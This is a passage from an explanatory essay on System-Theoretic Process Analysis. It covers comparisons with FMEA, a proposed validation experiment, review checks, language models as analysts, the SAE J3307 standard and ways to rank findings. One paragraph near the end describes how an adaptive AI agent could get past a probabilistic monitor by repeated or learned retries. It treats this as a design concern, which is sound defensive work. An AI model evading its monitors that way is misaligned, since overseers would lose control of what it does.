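The STPA describes causes better than the FMEA, which often gives little more than "software defect". The STPA lists delayed signals, corrupted signals and controllers with incomplete process models, which are more useful to a designer. Some of this detail is repetitive, though, because a missing or delayed signal is listed as a cause of many hazards.

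The study may underestimate STPA. Sulaman had at most five years of experience in the field, and each method had only one analyst, so differences in the results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The driver also has very little to do in the system they analyzed, which may be why neither analyst found any hazards involving human error. A hospital where managers, radiologists and a vendor all affect the same queue would test STPA on the kind of problem its advocates care about most.

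### Google's pilot

In 2021, Falzone and Thomas reported on a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. The engineers found defects that had reportedly caused at least four major incidents.

This is a stronger result than a longer list of hypothetical hazards, because the defects had done real damage. But the incidents had already happened, and hindsight could have affected the result. An engineer who has heard about an outage, even vaguely, is likely to look harder at the software involved. Whoever matches defects to incidents also knows how each incident turned out, which makes connections easier to see.

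The number four means little unless we also know how many major incidents the same software had over the period and how many defects the engineers listed. If there were five incidents, the analysis accounted for nearly all of them, but if there were 40, it may have missed 36. The number of defects matters because a long enough list will match some incidents by luck. Also, no second pair of engineers spent the same five months on an FMEA, or simply on reading the code and the old incident reports, for comparison.

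According to Google's later article *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, STPA revealed previously unknown problems, and engineers fixed them before they caused an outage. This claim doesn't depend on hindsight, but once a problem is fixed, nobody can observe whether it would have taken a service down or sat in the code harmlessly for years.

Google's overall record of outages wouldn't show whether STPA reduces them either. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Sloss (2024) write that failures became rarer over 25 years even as Google's services grew. They credit much of that progress to the established methods of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. If outages were already becoming rarer, a further fall after Google adopted STPA could be the old trend continuing. Google could learn more by training some randomly chosen teams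 in STPA a year before the others and comparing the two groups' outages during that year.

### Why a longer list may not be a better one

Most comparisons count items, and the count depends on how finely the analysts divide them. In the collision avoidance study, Sulaman examined how each of 14 commands and signals could be unsafe. His table has 41 entries describing something dangerous, which he merged into 22 hazards. For example, he counted a vehicle signal that is missing, wrong or late as one hazard instead of three. If he had counted the entries separately, the totals would have been 41 for STPA and 21 for FMEA, although the STPA analysis would have identified no additional dangers.

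"Hazard" also means different things in the two analyses, so their totals of "hazards found" are not comparable. In Beer's FMEA, every failure mode is a hazard. Many of the STPA hazards, such as a missing brake signal, would be unsafe control actions or causes under the definitions in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. By those definitions, both lists mostly describe different ways that the same few hazards can arise, such as the car getting too close to an obstacle or braking hard on a clear road.

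Sulaman and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, the people who compared STPA with older methods had often helped to develop STPA. They describe two such studies, one of a Japanese cargo spacecraft and one of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean. In both, the researchers compared a new STPA analysis with an existing analysis by someone else, and reported that STPA found causes the older analysis did not include.

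The findings may still be true, but the order of work favours the second team. Its analysts may have read the earlier report, and they know that a paper reporting nothing new is unlikely to be published. A fair comparison would also count what a new FMEA team added after the STPA team had finished. The same caution applies to a nuclear study that Zhong and colleagues describe, in which STPA identified every hazard scenario that FMEA and other techniques had already found in the cooling system of a refuelling pool. That result is more convincing if the STPA analysts hadn't seen the earlier scenarios.

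Some comparisons contain no counts. Zhong and colleagues, who work for the carmaker BYD, rate four methods in a table. On attention to interactions between components, STPA gets "Excellent" and both FMEA and fault trees get "Poor". On component reliability, FMEA gets "Excellent" and STPA gets "Medium". The ratings fairly summarize what analysts are supposed to look at with each method, but they are not evidence of what analysts find. In the braking study, FMEA found three of the five interaction hazards, which seems better than "Poor".

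The lack of data on false alarms is an even bigger gap in the evidence. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they don't report how many irrelevant hazards each method found. Suppose one method gives a hospital 60 items, of which 30 are real problems, and another gives it 35 items, of which 28 are real. If staff need two hours to check each item, the first method finds two more real problems but takes 50 more hours of checking. That extra time might be worthwhile if it prevents a missed brain bleed, but not if it only fixes a badly labelled button.

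### A test that would settle it for AI

A better experiment would measure how many later incidents each team had foreseen, instead of counting items. It would cover several real AI deployments, such as triage tools in different hospitals. Teams would analyse a deployment using a fixed set of documents about it and interviews of equal length with its staff.

The experiment should have four kinds of team:

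- teams using STPA
- teams running a reverse stress test from a list of components
- teams running a reverse stress test on a model that includes the links between the parts
- experienced engineers with no prescribed method

The third kind of team is included because, in the constructed hospital comparison, finding the failure depended on whether the model linked the threshold to the queue. Without those teams, better results for STPA could mean only that any description that includes the links works better than a list of parts. The fourth kind would show whether a method adds anything to experience.

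Every team should get the same number of hours, and those hours should be logged. *STPA for Program Management Burden or Boon* (2025) suggests that about 50 person-hours is realistic. It describes an STPA of a programme that curates training material about generative AI, for which two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. The presenters called the result accurate but not exhaustive. Training should be additional and longer than the two hours the Stuttgart students had, because a poorly trained STPA team's results would reflect the training more than the method. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure even in a two-day workshop.

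**Number of teams.** The unit of analysis is the team, because its members influence one another. Suppose STPA teams foresee 50% of incidents on average and component-based teams foresee 35%, and that teams using the same method typically differ from their average by 15 points. The usual sample-size formula then gives about 16 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four kinds would require 64 teams and 3,200 hours of analysis, or somewhat under two years of one person's work. If the true difference were half as large, the experiment would need about four times as many teams. Either way, it would need more than one or two deployments, because teams that study the same hospital face the same incidents.

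**Blinding.** The teams shouldn't know about past incidents or which method the organisers expect to win. An editor who takes no part in the scoring should rewrite every entry as a plain sentence about what happens and who gets hurt, because phrases like "unsafe control action" and "failure mode" would reveal the method to the scorers.

Each team's list should have at most 40 entries, so that no team can win by including everything. That limit would leave room for all of the hospital's broad scenarios.

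The organisers would seal the lists and wait a year or two. People who haven't seen the lists would record incidents and near misses at each deployment and label each one as a component failure, an interaction failure or both. Two scorers would then decide independently whether an entry predicted an incident. Under a rule fixed in advance, an entry would count only if it described the mechanism as well as the outcome. If a patient is harmed because the managers lowered the flagging threshold when the queue was nearly full, "radiologists may read urgent scans late" shouldn't count, because it would match almost any incident in the department.

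**False alarms.** An entry that hasn't come true within two years may still be correct, because it may describe a rare event. Engineers could instead try to reproduce a random sample of entries from each kind of team on a test copy of the system. The share that are impossible or harmless would be a reasonable estimate of wasted effort.

Sealing the lists creates an ethical problem, because the organisers can't withhold a finding that a tool is likely to hurt someone next month. But once the hospital fixes the flaw, the incident never happens and the team gets no credit for its best work. One solution is to send urgent findings to an independent safety officer, who has the flaw reproduced on the test copy before the hospital fixes it. A reproduced flaw would count as an incident for every team that had listed it. The officer would have to apply the same standard of urgency to every finding,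 without knowing which method produced it.

With AI, the vendor may also update the model during the two years. The organisers should keep incidents that follow an update but report them separately, because no team could have read about a feature that didn't exist yet. A good team might well have warned, though, that nobody tells the managers when the model changes.

A cheaper version, taking weeks rather than years, would use past incidents that the teams don't know about. The organisers would give the teams only documents from before the incidents, then score their lists against the hospital's files. This works only if the incidents never reached the news and the choice of documents doesn't hint at them.

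The most important result would be how many interaction failures each team foresaw, counted separately from other failures. If STPA teams foresaw clearly more of them than every other kind of team, with no more false alarms, that would be good evidence for the method's central claim. If they did better only than the teams that worked from a list of components, the advantage would come from the links in the model, and a hospital could get most of the benefit by adding those links to whatever method it already uses.

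## Checking an analysis and deciding what to fix first

Most people who receive a finished STPA, such as a hospital board or a regulator, did not write it. They have to decide whether to trust its tables and which fixes to fund first. A careful reviewer would send the hospital's analysis back.

### Four checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by tracing every requirement to a loss. For example, R-1 (the managers can see the queue) traces through LS-1 (they see only the tool's sensitivity), UCA-1 (they lower the threshold when the queue is nearly full) and H-1 (a late reading) to L-1 (the death or injury of a patient). If a requirement has no chain to a loss, either it is unnecessary or the list of losses is incomplete. Software can confirm that the links exist, but a person has to read them to judge whether they make sense.

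Tracing in the other direction as well can reveal gaps. All four of the hospital's requirements lead back to H-1, and so only to L-1 and L-2. None protects equal treatment (L-3) or privacy (L-4). The analysts wrote UCA-8 about unequal misses but developed no scenarios for it, and they never examined what the archive administrator could do wrong. H-2, a report that omits an urgent finding, has no unsafe control actions. The table of requirements looks complete but doesn't show these gaps.

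Next, the reviewer looks for controllers without feedback. For each unsafe control action, the reviewer asks how the controller would know that the context that makes the action unsafe is present. Nobody at the hospital receives the share of missed scans for each group of patients, so nobody would notice UCA-8. New requirements can also create gaps. R-3 gives the duty manager 15 minutes to decide whether to call in a radiologist, but the duty manager isn't in the control structure, and R-1 doesn't guarantee that the queue display reaches whoever is on duty at night. The reviewer should redraw the diagram with the requirements in place and check it again.

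The third check is to sample the contexts that the analysts pruned. The reviewer expands the merged rows, picks some contexts at random and judges them without looking at the original answers. If the reviewer finds no wrong answers in a sample of 60, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers in the whole set are wrong (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). This catches careless pruning, but with 8,192 contexts it still leaves room for about 400 mistakes. Sampling also misses variables that matter only over many actions, like the patient's group in UCA-8, so the reviewer should ask about each pruned variable separately.

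Finally, a second team repeats part of the work, such as everything to do with the managers. This team needs the same documents and interviews but shouldn't see the first analysis. Suppose the first team found 20 unsafe control actions, the second found 15, and 12 were the same. The formula biologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping gives a total of 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The teams found 23 between them, so they probably missed about two. This is likely an underestimate, because the formula assumes that the teams miss actions independently, and both teams will tend to miss actions that are hard to spot.

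### Why analysts differ

Two competent teams won't produce the same STPA, because each has to decide which losses to list, where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which scenarios belong together. Carlucci and colleagues call this variation "a standard property of qualitative systems-safety methods". They argue that it isn't a defect, because the methods are meant to make such judgements open to audit, not to remove them.

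The reply is fair for judgements that somebody wrote down, such as the hospital's decision to leave the vendor's revenue off its list of losses. But if nobody thought of a controller, there is no entry to audit, which is why the second team matters. A hospital may also know that a judgement can be audited, but it can't tell from that alone how much its results depend on whom it hired.

The two experiments that compared STPA with older methods can't show how much its results vary between analysts. In the Stuttgart study only one group applied STPA to each system, and in the braking study only one analyst used it. It would be fairly simple to measure the variation by having several teams analyse the same system from the same documents and comparing their results.

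The comparison needs care because teams name the same things differently. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared analyses written by different language models. Its first program matched entries by identifier and reported 100% disagreement when the models used different names for the same controllers. A later version matched entries by shared words, but on most kinds of entry it still found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than a comparison by meaning did.

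### Language models as analysts

That July 2026 study is also a useful test of language models as analysts. In its tool, an ordinary program controls the structure of the analysis and a language model supplies the content, starting with the losses, hazards and control structure. The program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why that combination doesn't apply.

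This stops the model from skipping a type. The researchers call this completeness "by construction", but a controller that the model leaves out gets no slots. With the hospital's first draft, the program would have filled every slot for the four controllers and produced nothing about the archive administrator.

Five models analysed three conventional systems: emergency braking in a car, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o produced 45. The four models other than GPT-4o each gave mostly similar counts when rerun, so chance probably explains little of the gap. The longer lists may partly reflect finer wording. One model returned eight truncated answers, which the program recorded as "not applicable". The log records the truncation, but a reviewer who skims the table could easily assume those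 eight entries are safe.

The researchers then used the tool to analyse itself. Their own STPA of such tools had produced eight governance rules, such as a requirement to log every call to a model and record the model's version. The tool derived all eight when it used Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, but only three with GPT-4o and its smaller version. The researchers conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor.

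This is a weaker result than it sounds, because the models had the eight rules in their instructions at the time.

With no rules in the instructions, the weaker pair mentioned six of the eight rules, twice as many as with the full set. An earlier run had suggested the opposite trend, but the researchers report that it disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. They counted rules by searching for keywords, which favours longer texts. When they expanded the description of the tool from 66 words to 490 without adding any components, the count rose from four to eight.

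Their test of the models' behaviour is more useful. They wrote 20 requests meant to provoke errors, such as invented citations or an omitted type of unsafe action, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding 21 specific rules for doing STPA raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. With a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest instead, the average was 1.05. Anyone who uses a model for STPA should therefore give it detailed instructions, although the same researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide.

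No practising safety engineer scored any of these analyses, so nobody knows how many of the 183 entries were right or what an expert would have added. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* comes closer to a comparison with people. Its tests used STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and it reports "a high degree of accuracy" on tasks within them. But completing an analysis that a person has already framed is easier than framing one. A 2023 study by Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT, but models have changed too much since then for it to settle the question.

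For now, the best-supported use of AI models in STPA is the tedious work of going through a checklist of ways an action can go wrong. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found models effective at this and left the review to practitioners. The danger is that practitioners accept too many of the model's suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, cites several studies of this bias. A simple precaution is for practitioners to write their own list for one controller before they see the model's.

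### What SAE J3307 requires

SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known as J3307, defines the terms, steps and deliverables of an STPA. A customer paying for an STPA can cite it in the contract and hold the supplier to it, whereas before 2025 there was no agreed standard to cite. A companion document, J3187, explains how to do the analysis.

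Mark Vernacchia chairs the task force that wrote the SAE J3307 standard. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that each sub-step has objectives, activities and required deliverables, which the team must document. The standard also covers management support, who should take part, the role of an experienced facilitator, and an implementation plan. One appendix deals with risk estimation. *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (Vernacchia, 2025) reports that the task force used SAE's existing FMEA standard as a template, which helped when a committee member doubted that STPA should have a standard.

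*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit against J3307 of an STPA project with disappointing results. A government had funded a talented team for several years to apply STPA to an important information system. Of the 70 items on the auditors' worksheet, two didn't apply, 57 scored zero, ten were partly addressed, one was mostly addressed and none was fully addressed. The team had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of the required activities. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no implementation plan.

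The standard came out in March 2025, so the team can't have followed it from the start. Thomas and Young say the audit answered questions about the lack of progress that people might otherwise have put down to "STPA doesn't work". They may well be right, but both of them helped develop the method or its security version, and they don't report how a successful project scores on the same worksheet. If successful projects also score badly, a bad score doesn't explain the lack of progress.

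A high score would also have limits, because the hospital could document every sub-step and still write its list of losses without consulting any patients.

### Ranking findings without probabilities

Even a good analysis usually contains more findings than anyone can fix at once. Ranking them by the severity of the worst loss each could cause puts findings that could kill a patient above those that could only cause an embarrassing delay. It doesn't help order the hospital's four loss scenarios, because they all lead to H-1 and so could all kill someone.

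Counting the losses each hazard can lead to gives a finer ranking, but sometimes an unreasonable one. H-3 (unequal waits) can lead to three losses and H-1 (late readings) to two, but the extra loss doesn't justify putting H-3 first if late readings are killing people. The count works better as a tie-breaker.

Analysts can also rank requirements by the number of hazardous scenarios each one protects against, as *Development of functional safety requirements for DP driven servicing of wind turbines* (Puisa et al., 2019) does. For the hospital, R-3 (adding a radiologist) covers four scenarios, R-2 (the rule on lowering the threshold) covers three, and R-1 (the queue display) and R-4 (checking updates) cover one each. But the duty manager can't respond to a queue that nobody can see, so R-1 has to come before R-3 despite its low count. R-1 is probably also the cheapest, and fixing easy things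 first is often sensible as long as the hard ones aren't put off indefinitely.

El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a more elaborate scheme in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*. They found 318 unsafe control actions in the operation of electric aircraft that take off vertically, and marked 110 as high priority. They multiply a severity score from 1 to 20 by a score from 1 to 6 for the controller's position in the control structure, with the regulator at the top and the aircraft's commander at the bottom. Experts then score each action separately on criteria such as how hard it is to detect.

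The multiplication can rank a less severe outcome above a more severe one. A commander's action that could kill everyone scores 20 × 1 = 20, while a regulator's action that could cause damage worth up to a quarter of the aircraft's cost scores 5 × 6 = 30. The experts' scores, which form the other axis of the final chart, may correct this, but only by counteracting the first axis.

To make the experts' ranking more objective, the researchers randomly vary each score by up to 10% across 1,000 simulations and check whether the order changes. This tests whether the ranking is sensitive to small changes in the scores, but it can't show that the experts were right. Experts also score an action's likelihood as 0 if existing regulations already deal with it, and the simulations never vary that judgement because 10% of zero is zero. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025)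 extends the approach from unsafe actions to requirements.

Carlucci and colleagues, who had also declined to estimate probabilities, leave ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident history.

### Can a list without likelihoods guide spending?

A thesis on subsea equipment, *Prioritization Approach for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (PA-STPA)*, criticizes STPA for producing so many scenarios and constraints that it became hard to allocate resources, and for having no step for setting priorities, unlike the traditional tools. A hospital with money for only one improvement needs to know whether a problem is likely to occur every week or once a century.

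People usually rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Nancy Leveson argues that the likelihoods often have no real basis, because past data are a poor guide to a system with new software or a new use. For example, the official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. It considered only backup hardware and rigorous software development, but backup hardware doesn't prevent design errors, and rigorous coding doesn't fix a bad requirement. An STPA of the helicopter found realistic ways that every failure dismissed as improbable could happen.

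Leveson also describes a case in which people ignored an STPA of a naval vessel's positioning system and put the vessel into service based on its official assessment. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, in what sounded like one of the STPA's scenarios. Leveson calls her evidence anecdotal, and hindsight is a problem here, as it was in Google's pilot. She describes some of the Black Hawk scenarios as "relatively likely", which is itself an estimate of likelihood.

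She proposes instead replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls, rated from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest). Her method gives the following result for the hospital.

| Scenario | Control | Level |
|---|---|---|
| LS-1: The managers don't know the queue is nearly full. | A queue display | 2: design reduces the cause |
| LS-2: They know, but lower the threshold anyway. | A rule against it | 4: only training and procedures |
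| LS-3: A technician restores an old settings file. | The tool rejects unapproved thresholds | 1: design eliminates the cause |
| LS-4: A vendor update raises the model's scores. | The vendor compares both versions before installing the update | 3: somebody detects and mitigates the cause |

On this scale, LS-2 deserves the most attention. If the tool refused any lower threshold while the queue was nearly full, LS-2 would move up to level 1 or 2. The scale therefore partly measures how hard the hospital has looked for good controls. That is useful to measure, but it isn't likelihood, so a scenario that happens every month can get the same level as one that may never happen.

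The objection is strongest where people can count events, and a working AI deployment often produces plenty of counts. The hospital can therefore put a few scenarios into a quantitative model and check how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a threshold that is too low causes five late readings a day. If LS-1 happens twice a year and goes unnoticed for 30 days each time, it causes 300 late readings a year. If LS-4 happens four times a year and somebody notices within two days each time, it causes at most 40. The estimate for LS-1 could be seven times too high and LS-1 would still come first, assuming both cost about the same to fix.

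This doesn't work for a failure that has never happened, or after an update that makes the old counts irrelevant. In those cases Leveson's scale is a better guide than an invented probability.

### When someone is trying to cause the loss

Frequencies are even less useful against an attacker, who can choose when to act. William Young created a security version of the method, STPA-Sec, and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* also covers cyber security. The control structure stays much the same, but analysts consider deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. In LS-3, a technician restores an old settings file by mistake. An attacker would restore it on the busiest afternoon of the week and freeze the queue display first. An attacker can easily make two safeguards fail together, even if they rarely fail on the same day by accident. SAE's task force was still writing an appendix on security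 engineering in September 2025.

Controls are harder to assess when the controlled process can adapt to them, as an AI agent might. Suppose a monitor blocks each harmful change with 90% probability, independently of the others. If the agent can keep trying variations, the chance that at least one gets through in 20 attempts is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). An agent that learns from each refusal would succeed more often. Requiring the monitor to block 90% of harmful changes therefore provides almost no protection unless the number of attempts is also limited.

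The analyst should also treat such an agent as a controller with its own process model, and ask what that model includes about the people and programs that oversee the agent. Feedback that passes through the agent, such as its explanation of its own code, needs a check that the agent can't influence. Adaptation can happen without bad intentions: a vendor whose contract specifies only sensitivity will probably tune its model for sensitivity, and the hospital's queue will grow.

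### Cost and updating

A first STPA can be fairly quick. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training, followed by a project with a facilitator and periodic reviews. They report that the US Air Force followed these steps in about one to two weeks before a flight test of an AI-flown aircraft. The part-time pilot project at Google took months, so a board should ask what an estimate covers.

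Language models make an analysis cheap to write, but checking it can take many hours. All the experiments in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* cost some tens of dollars in model use. At ten minutes per entry, an engineer would need about 30 hours to check the 183 unsafe control actions from Claude Sonnet 4 and less than eight hours to check the 45 from GPT-4o.

The analysis also needs updating when the model changes. The losses rarely change, so the hospital doesn't have to start again. It should first ask the vendor whether the new version can do anything the old one couldn't. For each new control action, the hospital adds an arrow to the control structure and identifies the unsafe control actions and scenarios. It then repeats the measurements behind every assumption that refers to the old version, and reruns the tests attached to its requirements.

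If a language model redoes the whole analysis after an update, changes in the results are hard to interpret. When Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the same tool three times, the number of unsafe control actions it identified varied by about 7%. A new entry might therefore come from the update or only from variation between runs.

Risk can also rise without an update, as staff leave and workloads grow. Leveson mentions Active STPA, a method Diogo Castilho developed to find early signs of such changes while a system is in use. The hospital could count the shifts in which the queue comes within three places of full. If that number rises from two a month to ten, the managers have a reason to act before any scan is late.
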